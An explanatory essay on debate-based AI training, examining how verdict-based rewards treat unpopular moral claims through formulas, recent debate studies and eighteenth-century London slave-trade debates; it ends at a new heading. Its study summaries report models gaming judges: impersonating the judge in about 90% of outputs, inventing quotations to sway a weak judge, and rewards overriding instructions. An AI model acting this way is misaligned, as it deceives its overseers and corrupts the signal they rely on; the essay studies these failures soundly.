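# Verdict-based debate rewards and moral truths that first seem wrong

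## What is a verdict-based debate reward, and why might it count against moral progress?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worked out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Whether the judge is a person, a panel or another model, the reward is verdict-based, meaning that it depends only on which side the judge favors, so a system that wins with a fallacy gets the same reward as one that wins with a proof.

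A developer can often look up whether a judge got a mathematics problem right, but nobody can do that for a moral question. Parts of the case against slavery, and of the case for protecting animals, appear to be late-accepted claims, which are claims that most judges at first rejected and that later became widely accepted, whether or not they are true. If people today are as wrong about something as their ancestors were about slavery, a system that learns from their verdicts may learn to argue for the mistake.

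### How the game runs

One example is a five-step debate about whether it is wrong to raise chickens for meat in crowded indoor sheds, a common way of farming them.

1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. Alice answers that the practice is wrong, Bob that it is acceptable. They could also have given the same answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Alice might begin with how the birds suffer. Bob might reply that cheap food for people matters more than the discomfort of a chicken, and Alice might then ask whether the judge would accept that reasoning about dogs.
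4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its own probability of winning.

If the judge picks Alice with probability *p*, Alice's training pushes *p* up and Bob's pushes it down. The reward has no term for whether the sheds are in fact wrong. Irving and colleagues do suggest mentioning truth in the judge's instructions, with the wording "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing," but the judge has to apply that instruction using their own idea of what is true.

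This is a free-choice debate, in which each debater picks the answer it will defend. In an assigned-side debate, the experimenter assigns the answers. Irving and colleagues prefer free choice for the finished method because it doesn't require any system to try to fool the judge. It also means that no debater is assigned to argue for the chickens.

A single debate follows only one line of argument. In the 2018 paper's example, about where to go on vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. If both debaters are strong, each has picked its best available move, so the path they took is evidence about the paths they skipped. Similarly, a novice can learn something about a Go opening by watching two experts play one game. This depends on the debate ending at a question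 the judge can answer correctly, such as how long it takes to get a passport. A debate about chicken sheds may well end at the question of how much a bird's suffering counts, which is close to the debaters' original disagreement.

Two practical details make the judge's opinions matter more than they would in a courtroom. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expect a model trained to predict human verdicts to decide most debates. After training, a user can also stop the game after step 2 and take the answer. Someone who asks the finished system about chicken farming may therefore see only the answer it has learned to predict would win, without the case for the other side.

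### Why anyone would use it without an answer key

The case for debate assumes, as Irving and colleagues claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this empirical claim holds, honest answers win and training favors them, even when the judge could never have found them alone.

If developers had another source of truth, such as an answer key, they would train on that instead of a judge's verdicts, as Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) say the same in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and they list "subjective value judgments" among the kinds of task where methods like debate are most needed. Their experiment, at Google DeepMind, used mathematics so that they could check the results. One model played both Alice, who proposed a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. A weaker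 model voted eight times on each debate, and Alice's reward was her share of the votes. When the researchers trained the model without a critic, it learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and it held up much better as training went on.

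That is encouraging for mathematics, but nobody knows how far it carries over to moral questions, such as those about chickens. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found on code and logic problems that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They caution against assuming that the result transfers to "fuzzier domains." In ethics, it is hard to say how one would even measure whether the critic met that condition.

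### The view the verdict should track

Proposals in this literature aim to train AI systems on something closer to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium than to people's current opinions. Reflective equilibrium is the view a person would reach after unlimited information and thought had removed the conflicts among their judgments and principles. Irving and Askell describe a person who has been told about their biases, has access to all the world's knowledge and can think for as long as they like. No such person exists, so the definition can't serve as a training signal. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving presents debate as a practical substitute. The debaters search the possible arguments and show the judge the ones that matter, which compresses a very long reflection into a short exchange.

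His favorite illustration is a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded white or Black. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names significantly more often. Suppose one debater tells the judge, "You may be reacting to the name." Most people already believe that the name should not count, so the debater only has to bring their judgment into line with a principle they hold.

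The chicken case might work like that too. Most people think needless cruelty is wrong, and Alice can try to show that the sheds are a case of it. But Bob can say that the cruelty is not needless, or that the principle doesn't cover chickens, and many judges will find that this fits their other beliefs. Whether debate can lead judges to a late-accepted claim may depend on how much of the argument for it they already accept.

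In a talk at EA Global London in 2018, Askell offered a hypothesis, which she called speculative, that debate amplifies judges' better qualities when their rationality and goodness are above some threshold. Below it, she suggested, debaters do better by appealing to the judges' worse qualities, and the judging deteriorates. She and Irving later added in a paper that the threshold could differ widely from question to question. That would be a problem for moral questions, because the same panel could be good enough to judge disputes about contract law but not about the treatment of animals.

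Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of reasoning and other things, and they expect disagreement between people and between cultures to remain after reflection. In the interview, Irving also asks whether to let each person reflect first and then take a vote, or to hold a debate and have everyone vote on who won. He sees drawbacks in both and suspects the answer is some hybrid. Which procedure is used could decide the result for a claim that most people reject today but would accept on reflection.

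### The worry as an argument

The case against verdict-based rewards on moral questions has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A verdict-based reward pays a debater for winning the judge's favor and for nothing else.
2. Judges favor the side that they find more convincing.
3. Some true moral claims fail to convince most judges of their day, even after a good debate.
4. So, on those claims, a verdict-based reward pays more for defending the false side than the true one.

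Premise 1 follows from the definition of the reward, and premise 2 is nearly a truism. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and in particular on its last five words. Most people start out thinking the sheds are acceptable, but that is no objection to debate, because the arguments are meant to change minds. The worry arises only if they still think so after Alice has made the best case anyone could make.

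One can also make the argument without the word "true," by putting late-accepted claims in premise 3. The conclusion is then only that the reward counts against opinions that later generations will hold. If moral progress means an improvement in moral belief or practice, and not merely a change, someone would still have to show that the later generations were right before concluding that the reward counts against moral progress.

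Irving and colleagues raised this problem themselves in their 2018 paper. After describing a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, they granted that a reader could believe in debate for photographs but doubt it for ethics, and asked, "In particular, will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then checking whether the bias shrinks as debates get longer. They also discussed belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and closed the paper by calling for experiments on moral questions with biased judges.

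Irving and Askell suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for belief bias. They acknowledge that this works well against scattered errors but badly against shared ones. If eleven judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of siding with Bob after hearing the debate, the majority sides with Bob about 75% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that language models, when free to choose a side, lean toward the judge's view. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side each of four models favored on 145 contested questions from a pool made up mostly of moral dilemmas. They then described to each model a judge with the opposite outlook and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the judge's side. The study tested existing models without training them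 to debate, so it can't show what such training would do. It is also unclear whether switching sides was good strategy, because the same models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally favored. However, the judge who decided those debates was told to stay objective and did not play the judge with the opposing outlook.

Irving's best reply to the worry is probably that a debater can also win by arguing that nobody knows the answer yet. In the interview, he says he would not trust even reflective equilibrium if it recommended locking in our present values, and he hopes the winning answer on hard moral questions will be to wait. That would be better than a confident mistake. But the judge has to be convinced that nobody knows yet, and a judge who is sure that chicken farming is fine will not be. The chickens also bear the harm of waiting, because the farms keep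 operating while people deliberate.

### Two senses of "good"

A defender of debate might answer that no one promised the method would find moral truth. Irving and Askell distinguish training AI systems to identify actions that humans consider good from training them to identify actions that are good in some objective and universal sense, even if most people alive disagree. They take no position on whether anything is good in the universal sense, but write that either way this sense is "not yet available as a target for AI training."

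This seems right, and it removes one version of the worry. If the wrongness of the sheds doesn't depend at all on what any human would think on reflection, then debate misses it because debate was never designed to find it, and every other method that learns from human judgment misses it too.

The other version of the argument, in which "true" in premise 3 just means "what these same judges would accept at reflective equilibrium," still works. There may be claims that the judges would accept after unlimited thought but reject after twenty minutes with a transcript. On those claims, a verdict-based reward misses the target its own designers chose. This objection doesn't depend on any view about objective morality.

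Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, made a related complaint about a simpler system, Delphi. Jiang and colleagues had trained Delphi to reproduce crowd workers' moral judgments, using the majority opinion of three workers as the correct label. Talat and colleagues argue that averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox because the ox has a weight that one can check, whereas an average of moral judgments frequently reflects the majority or the status quo. Their examples are past American acceptance of slavery and homophobia, and present anti-Roma prejudice in Europe. They appeal to the same history as the argument here, but they would not be comfortable with premise 3 as it stands, since they deny that morality has checkable answers of that kind.

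On their account, moral views change through open disagreement, including debate. Training by debate only partly resembles this process, so it may not fix Delphi's problems. When people argue in public, some of them change their minds, and the next argument starts from different views. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge model frozen throughout training, which makes sense for mathematics. On moral questions, a frozen judge would keep its initial views through every debate, however many good arguments those debates contained.

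### What would have to be true

The worry bundles together several questions, and evidence on one of them does little to settle the others.

- Mechanism: does a debater that keeps losing with an unpopular position abandon it, or learn to argue it better?
- History: did abolitionists and early defenders of animals lose before audiences that had heard them out, or did they mostly fail to get a hearing? Only the first kind of defeat resembles a lost debate.
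- Persuasion: how far can argument move people on a moral matter about which they have already made up their minds?
- Truth: when a later generation accepts what an earlier one rejected, is that evidence that the claim was right? Opinions also change through self-interest, fashion and conquest.
- Remedy: if the worry is sound, could some other reward do better, or does any reward that depends on how a debate comes out inherit the same fault?

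## What does training do to a position that most judges reject?

In free-choice debate, a debater that keeps losing with an unpopular answer will tend to drop it, so training changes which answer the system gives. In assigned-side debate, the debater can't drop the answer and will tend to practice arguing for it instead. Training then mostly changes how well the system argues, and the harm to the unpopular answer comes later, when somebody uses the verdicts.

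Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of assigned and chosen answers in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In their "open" debates, one debater defended the answer it would have given on its own, and its opponent defended the other. Judges were better at spotting a wrong choice in these debates than when a single adviser chose an answer and argued for it unopposed. But only one debater had a choice, and the researchers trained neither, so the comparison couldn't show how a reward would affect the choices.

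### When debaters choose their answers

Suppose the question about the chicken sheds has only two answers. The reform answer is that the sheds are wrong, and the status quo answer is that they are acceptable. Let *p* be the chance that the reform side wins when the debaters disagree and argue equally well. Equal skill is a fair starting assumption, since a single model usually plays both debaters. If both debaters give the same answer, suppose each wins half the time. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

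If Bob gives the reform answer with probability *r*, Alice's expected reward is:

- for the reform answer, *r* × 1/2 + (1 − *r*) × *p*
- for the status quo answer, *r* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*) × 1/2

The reform figure minus the status quo figure is *p* − 1/2, which doesn't depend on Bob's choice. If *p* is below one half, the status quo answer is dominant for Alice, meaning that she does better with it whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so at equilibrium both debaters say that the sheds are acceptable, and a user who stops the game after the opening answers sees only that answer.

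A position that wins 45% of its debates disappears as completely as one that wins 5%. This is a problem for late-accepted claims, because a claim that wins 45% of the time against settled opinion has come close to persuading people, while one that wins 5% of the time may just be silly. Someone looking at the trained system's answers couldn't tell the two apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of methods that train models on people's preferences, states the general result that if nothing holds the model near its starting point, the best policy is to give the highest-reward answer every time.

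The two positions fade at different speeds. In an idealized form of training, each update multiplies the odds of an answer by a factor that depends on its advantage in reward. The 45% position is 5 points short of even and the 5% position is 45 points short, so the 45% position takes nine times as long to fade under this rule. Stopping training early would preserve some of the difference between them.

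Real debates allow more than two answers, which may allow some progress toward a position that most judges reject. If one answer beats every rival more than half the time, both debaters end up giving it. "Acceptable, if the birds get twice the space" might beat both "acceptable" and "wrong," and the reward would then favor a partial reform over the status quo. Training wouldn't favor further reform until the judges were ready to accept it, which can't happen if the judge is frozen.

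### The pull of the starting model

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its starting point. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Let *q₀* be the chance that the starting model gives the reform answer, *q* the chance after training, and *b* the weight of the penalty. Alice now maximizes her expected reward minus

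*b* × [*q* ln(*q*/*q₀*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q₀*))]

A small increase in *q* raises her expected reward at the rate *p* − 1/2, and it raises the penalty at the rate *b* × [logit(*q*) − logit(*q₀*)], where logit(*q*) means ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), the logarithm of the odds. At the best *q* the two rates are equal, so

logit(*q*) = logit(*q₀*) + (*p* − 1/2)/*b*

The table gives *q* for a starting model that is evenly split (*q₀* = 0.5). The numbers are illustrative and come from the formula, not from an experiment.

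| Chance that reform wins a debate (*p*) | Chance of choosing reform, *b* = 0.05 | Chance of choosing reform, *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 0.30 | 0.018 | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | effectively 0 |

With the heavier penalty, the 45% position still appears in about a quarter of the system's answers, while the 5% position almost never does. Both are rare enough with the lighter penalty that few users would ever see them.

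The closest published result to this formula is for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved that if a share *p* of raters prefers one of two outputs, the optimal model gives that output with probability proportional to *q₀* × *p*^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. In terms of odds, the last term of the formula becomes logit(*p*)/β, because RLHF scores an output by the log-odds that people prefer it rather than by its win rate. Near an even split, logit(*p*) is about 4(*p* − 1/2), so a β of 0.1 in RLHF has roughly the same effect as a *b* of 0.025 in this formula.

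According to Slocum and colleagues, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, if raters split 80/20, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. By this comparison, the table's 0.05 is gentler than common practice, although a developer could choose a heavier penalty for debate.

The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point and also keeps its outputs varied. Soft Preference Learning, a proposed remedy, gives each of these effects its own weight. At one setting, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it, adjusted for the starting model. A position with 45% support could then appear in about 45% of answers instead of 0.7%. In practice, the best results came from a setting between this one and ordinary training, because quality suffers when the outputs become too varied. If the starting model is neutral, the majority's answer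 remains the more likely one at every setting.

The penalty preserves the starting model's leanings, so it does not always protect unpopular claims. A language model learns from the writing of its time, and one trained on texts from 1750 would presumably have begun with a low *q₀* for abolition. Suppose *q₀* is 0.01 and the reform side has become persuasive enough to win 55% of its debates. With *b* at 0.05, training raises the probability of the reform answer only to about 0.03. With *b* at 0.01, it rises to 0.60. The lighter penalty is better for reform here because it allows the judges' verdicts to outweigh the low starting probability.

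*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the starting model gives an answer no probability. The KL-penalized optimum then gives it none either, however much people like it. The paper calls the loss of minority opinions "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

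### When only one debater chooses

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiment, the critic, Bob, received one minus Alice's reward, so he gained only by getting the judge to reject her answer.

Suppose a developer used this format for the chicken question and Bob always argued for the opposite of whatever Alice said. Alice would get *p* for the reform answer and 1 − *p* for the status quo answer. The gap between them is 2*p* − 1, twice as large as when both debaters choose their answers. With *p* at 0.45 and *b* at 0.05, she would give the reform answer about 12% of the time instead of 27%. If attacking is easier than defending by the same amount against both answers, that advantage cancels out of the gap.

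The difference arises because a free-choice debater who gives the unpopular answer sometimes meets an opponent who has given the same answer, and then has an even chance of winning. With a dedicated critic, Alice faces the popular objection every time.

### Giving up or getting better

The formula's weakest assumption is that *p* is fixed. A debater may lose with the reform answer because it argues badly. With practice, it might find an argument that raises *p* from 0.45 to 0.55, and training would then push it toward that answer.

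In free-choice debate, each loss makes the debater less likely to give the reform answer again, so it gets less practice at defending it. Once *q* has fallen to 0.007, the debater takes the reform side in only seven debates out of a thousand. It will probably not find an argument that takes many attempts to discover, and *p* will stay low partly because training made the position rare so early. A developer who looked only at the final system might conclude that there were no good arguments for the position.

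Irving and colleagues describe a pressure that could work the other way. When only winning counts, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, as a losing Go player does by starting a large fight. The gamble might be a subtle argument with a small chance of proving important, or a lie. To discourage bad gambles, they suggest that the judge give a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or loss. This could hurt an unpopular moral claim as well as help it, since one of the discouraged gambles might have been the argument that eventually persuades people.

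### When the experimenter assigns the sides

Now suppose the developer tells Alice to argue for reform and Bob for the status quo, and swaps them in half of the debates. If *p* is 0.30, the model earns 0.30 on average when it argues for reform and 0.70 when it argues against. This gap can't change which side the model argues, because the model doesn't choose. Training compares one speech for reform with another, and strengthens whatever made the better speech win. The model therefore keeps searching for better arguments for reform, which it may stop doing early if it can choose its side.

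The judge still favors the status quo in 70% of debates, and a user who wants an answer instead of two speeches will get the judge's decision. The developer might also use the decisions as labels to train a second model that answers moral questions directly. If each label is just the answer that won most often, that model learns to call the sheds acceptable, and the labels again don't distinguish a position that wins 45% of the time from one that wins 5%. Labels that record the share of debates won would preserve the difference. The model could then report that the case for reform nearly convinces people, which would be more useful than leaving it out.

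Assigning sides also does little to train a debater that almost never wins. If the reward is 1 or 0 and *p* is the probability of winning, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when *p* is 0.02. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same speech and reinforce the better ones. At *p* = 0.02, all eight attempts in a group of eight will lose about 85% of the time, which leaves nothing to compare. At *p* = 0.5, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time. Assigning sides therefore gives the least protection to the claims furthest from acceptance. Rewarding the share of votes helps a little, since a speech that wins one vote out of eight then earns more than a speech that wins none.

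Another problem with training debaters on chicken farming is that the developer would be training two skills without knowing which was the skill of misleading people. Radhakrishnan in 2023 and Arnesen and colleagues in 2024 could tell which debater was learning to mislead, because they used reading-comprehension questions and, as Kenton and colleagues recount, had debaters defend the incorrect answer half the time.

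### What a learned judge does to questions no human judged

Irving and colleagues expect a model trained on human verdicts to judge most of the debates. This model has to predict what people would say about questions they never saw. Irving and colleagues hope it will need less data than the debaters do, because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Suppose people judge 500 debates about hens, pigs and dairy cows, and the side arguing for the animals loses 70% of them. A model trained on these verdicts might learn a narrow rule, such as that people like cheap eggs, or a broader one, that arguments from animal suffering lose to arguments from human benefit. Both rules fit the data, but the broader one also applies to fish, insects and octopuses, so the model may predict a *p* of 0.30 for a debate about octopus farming. At *b* = 0.05, a free-choice debater would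 then learn to oppose the farms in about 2% of its answers.

Human judges might have been easier to persuade about octopuses than about hens, since few people eat octopus every week. If the reform side would have won 55% of debates before human judges, the debater should have ended up at 73%. With the learned judge, it ended up below 50% on a question nobody had yet made up their mind about.

A learned judge can also extend human judges' good habits to new subjects. If human judges usually reward a debater for exposing a double standard, the learned judge may reward the same move on subjects where people would have missed it. Whether good or bad habits spread further depends on the data and the model, so the good ones may not offset the bad ones.

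Irving and colleagues suggest checking the learned judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates. This is sensible, but it catches the octopus error only if the test includes debates about octopuses. The judge could agree with people on 95% of debates while making most of its errors on unusual moral questions, because such questions are a small part of the total.

The judge may also not have been trained on debate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues used a publicly available language model, so any moral opinions it has come from its earlier training. They consider it natural for developers to have each generation of models judge the next. If each generation also starts where the last one finished, the shifts in the formula add up. With *p* at 0.45 and *b* at 0.05, the chance of the reform answer falls from 0.50 to 0.27, then to 0.12 and 0.05, even if the judges become no more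 hostile to it. Developers may well start each generation with fresh data, which would weaken the effect.

### Debate as an amplifier

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell develop Askell's idea of a threshold of judge quality. If a judge is biased but will correct the bias when someone points it out, the debates are less biased than the judge was. If the judge gladly accepts any statement that reinforces the bias, debaters do best by supplying such statements, and the debates are more biased. Irving and Askell describe the threshold as "only intuition" and warn that the region between the two kinds of judge could be very large.

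The formula behaves similarly, with its threshold at *p* = 1/2. At *b* = 0.01, if judges side with reform in 55% of debates, the trained system gives the reform answer 99.3% of the time. That falls to 0.7% if judges side with reform in 45% of debates. The smaller the penalty, the closer *p* must be to 1/2 for both answers to keep at least a 12% share. For that to happen, *p* must lie between 40% and 60% at *b* = 0.05, but between 48% and 52% at *b* = 0.01.

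This also depends on how the developer combines votes. Rewarding Alice with her share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, leaves her expected reward at *p*. If the developer instead gave the reward only for winning a majority of eleven independent judges, each with a 45% chance of siding with reform, the reform side's chance of winning would fall to about 37%. At *b* = 0.05, the chance that a free-choice debater gives the reform answer would fall from 0.27 to about 0.07.

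A judge who is above the line on most subjects can still fall below it on chickens. Irving and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which a debater's argument needs a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. For example, Alice and Bob might both know enough about birds to agree that a broken leg hurts a chicken about as much as it hurts a dog. If the judge doesn't believe this, Alice can't take her best argument any further.

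The mathematical case for debate doesn't remove this problem. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory given unlimited time, one can choose a simple judge under which the best play in a debate gives the right answer. But on moral questions, a developer has to use the judges who exist.

### Two studies with checkable answers

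Both 2026 studies of debate as a training signal used tasks with answers the researchers could check. Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its outputs. With a critic, the model did not develop these tricks, though it still took mathematical shortcuts.

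The effect of training on the debaters' instructions matters more for moral questions. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Early in training Bob often conceded, but late in training he rarely did, and the two prompts led to the same behavior. In some runs, the researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, and she ended up about as accurate as usual. In each case the reward overrode the instruction. This kept Alice accurate because in mathematics the right answer was easier to win with. A developer who told a debater to defend whatever it thought was right could expect the reward to override that instruction too, wherever the right answer tends to lose.

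The experiment also shows how much a win rate can depend on things other than the merits. In early runs Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. The researchers then limited him to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, Bob easily swayed it by inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the standard judge with a single critique.

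Limits like these may favor some moral positions over others. "It's only a chicken" takes four words, and a judge who already agrees needs no further argument, while the reply may take several paragraphs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They did not test subjective questions, but they expect sound reasoning to be harder to distinguish from merely persuasive reasoning on them.

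Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate a weak judge's labels would be as training rewards, but they did no training. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, and paired stronger debaters with weaker judges in five combinations. One model proposed a solution, a critic was free to agree or disagree, and the judge labeled the solution correct or incorrect. They compared this with a setup in which the proposer argued unopposed.

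The researchers scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rebuttals.

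Whether a pairing succeeded depended partly on what the judge did with the criticism. In the successful pairings, the judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In one of the failures, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged a larger model from the same family. When a critic was added, the judge started to summarize what the debaters said instead of testing it, and the share of its correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

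One result offers some hope for unpopular truths. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged the visual puzzles, it tended at first to reject correct solutions, and the largest effect of debate was to make it accept more of them. A moral truth that first seems wrong needs the same shift in its judges. However, Opus could test a proposed rule against the examples in the puzzle. Judges of the chicken debate can check whether the birds can walk, and perhaps whether they themselves would accept the same treatment of a dog, but they have no similar test for how much the suffering counts.

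Kenton and colleagues found a less hopeful result: even in mathematics, and even with the correct answers used for training, it was harder to train Bob to persuade the judge of the truth than to recognize it. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers attribute the slow improvement to a stubborn judge or noisy feedback.

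## Did positions now seen as moral progress lose before the audiences of their day?

Some did, but abolition of the slave trade, the most famous example, is a poor one. London audiences who paid to hear debates about the trade between 1788 and 1792 sided with the abolitionists in five of the six votes whose results survive, while the House of Commons kept the trade going. The early bills against cruelty to animals and the first parliamentary attempt to give women the vote are better examples, because they lost before people who had heard the case for them.

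A position's defeat supports the worry about verdict-based rewards only if the judges listened to a decent argument for it and still rejected it. If the judges stood to lose money or didn't turn up, a developer can reasonably hope that an attentive and disinterested panel would do better.

### Paying audiences on the slave trade

In the late eighteenth century, Londoners could pay, sometimes as little as sixpence, to attend a public debate and vote on the question at the end. These events closely resemble debate before a human panel. In *London debates*, Andrew (1994) collected the debating societies' newspaper notices, with the results where she could find them. According to one notice, in January 1790 the managers of the Coachmakers Hall society urged their audience to reflect calmly before raising their hands and to remember that "they sit as Judges in a Court of free Debate."

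The table lists every question about the slave trade, or about buying slave-grown produce, in the notices for 1788, 1789, 1791 and 1792. The 1792 notices come from British History Online's *London debates*, the web edition of the same collection. Many questions were debated over several evenings, and the table gives the date of the final evening.

| Date | Society | Question, in short | Side that won |
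|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Feb 1788 | School of Eloquence | Can justice, Christianity, policy or humanity justify the trade? | Against the trade |
| 6 Mar 1788 | Coachmakers Hall | Would total abolition suit Britain's political and commercial interests? | For the trade |
| 10 Mar 1788 | Westminster Forum | Can political or commercial advantages justify a free people in continuing it? | Unknown |
| 11 Mar 1788 | Original London Society | Which disgraced Britain more, abuses in India or the slave trade? | Unknown |
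| 8 Apr 1788 | La Belle Assemblée | Should the wives of peers and MPs press their husbands for abolition? | Unknown |
| 25 Sep 1788 | Coachmakers Hall | Can an advocate of the trade be a real friend to British liberties? | Against the trade |
| 8 Dec 1788 | Capel Court Society | Does tolerating slaving violate Britain's boasted liberties? | Unknown |
| 1 May 1789 | Westminster Forum | Is it wiser to abolish the trade or to restrict it? | Unknown |
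| 14 May 1789 | Coachmakers Hall | Would abolition be mistaken humanity that injures the country? | Against the trade, almost unanimously |
| 18 May 1789 | City Debates | Can legislators agree to abolition consistently with Britain's interests? | Unknown |
| 19 May 1791 | Coachmakers Hall | Would abolition or continuance do more for commerce and national dignity? | Against the trade, almost unanimously |
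| 9 Jun 1791 | Coachmakers Hall | Can humanity, justice or sound policy justify the trade? | Unknown |
| 1 Dec 1791 | Coachmakers Hall | Did abolitionist writings or the cruelty of the trade cause the revolt in Saint-Domingue? | Unknown |
| 12 Jan 1792 | Coachmakers Hall | Is it a duty to give up West Indian produce until abolition? | Against the trade, almost unanimously |
| 8 Mar 1792 | Coachmakers Hall | Who is most criminal: the traders and planters, the Commons, or people who buy sugar and rum? | Unknown |

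The abolitionists won five of the six known decisions, but nine results are missing, so their overall record is quite uncertain. Defenders of the trade had no side to vote for on two of those nine questions, the one about India and the one about who was most criminal. On the other thirteen of the fifteen questions, the abolitionists won at least five times and at most twelve.

The abolitionists' one known loss came in March 1788, after five evenings of debate at Coachmakers Hall on whether abolition would suit Britain's political and commercial interests. Two weeks earlier, the audience at the School of Eloquence had condemned the trade on a question that also mentioned justice, Christianity and humanity. Someone could consistently have voted with the majority both times by believing that the trade was wrong but that ending it would not suit Britain's interests, so the loss doesn't show that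 people rejected the moral claim. It suggests that an audience can remain unpersuaded by speakers, since most of those who spoke on the second evening seemed to favor abolition.

Fourteen months later, a group of merchants sent the same hall a question that invited the audience to call abolition "mistaken Humanity." Andrew records that the audience was almost unanimous for abolition. In May 1791 the hall debated commerce again, together with national dignity. This was nearly the question that the abolitionists had lost three years before, but Andrew again records an almost unanimous result for abolition.

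Opinions in the hall changed, but the people attending may have changed too. Either way, a judge model trained on the March 1788 verdict and then frozen, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, would have kept rewarding the argument that Britain needed the slave trade long after the real audience had dropped it.

### How far to trust these votes

The results usually come from a society's next advertisement, and the managers who placed it were selling tickets, so they had a reason to print decisions their customers would like. Andrew's *Introduction* (1994) to the collection puts the audiences of this period at between 400 and 1,200 people, but there is little evidence about who they were, and most of it comes from satirists or the societies' own publicity. People also chose which debates to attend, so a debate on whether to give up sugar probably attracted people who were already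 thinking of giving it up. Five of the six known decisions come from a single hall, so they are not six independent samples of London opinion.

The voting could be disorderly. One evening in February 1790, the City Debates could not reach a decision because many gentlemen held up both hands. A year later, a party of Calvinists occupied the same society's hall early, spoke one after another for most of the evening and then demanded a vote. The managers responded by limiting speeches to ten minutes and barring two speakers in a row from the same side, rules that would be familiar to a designer of AI debate.

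Defenders of the slave trade may not have had a fair hearing either. When Coachmakers Hall opened its debate on the merchants' question in May 1789, only one man spoke against abolition, and an African speaker answered him. In January 1792 a speaker displayed an iron mask that slaveholders used for punishment, and the doorkeeper gave away a pamphlet on the subject. These votes show that hundreds of Londoners could accept a strong case for abolition when they heard one, but not how often it would have won against an equally strong opponent, which is the quantity *p* in the training formula.

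They also don't show that the audiences were good at finding the truth. In September 1789, after a Dr. Yeldall had given a demonstration with his apparatus, the City Debates decided almost unanimously that his practice of animal magnetism, a supposed healing force, rested on sound philosophy.

Still, the halls had African and female speakers, whom Parliament lacked. At the School of Eloquence in February 1788, an African man described his own experience of the trade, and a week later a woman spoke against it to repeated applause. According to *'An Absurd Rage for Public Speaking'* (2024), an article in the journal *Slavery & Abolition*, an unidentified woman known as the "Fair Orator" argued for abolition before hundreds of people on 11 May 1789, the night before Parliament's first debate on ending the trade. The managers had also announced Olaudah Equiano, who had survived enslavement and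 had just published his memoirs. No result survives from the 11 May debate.

### Women, animals and the gallows in the same halls

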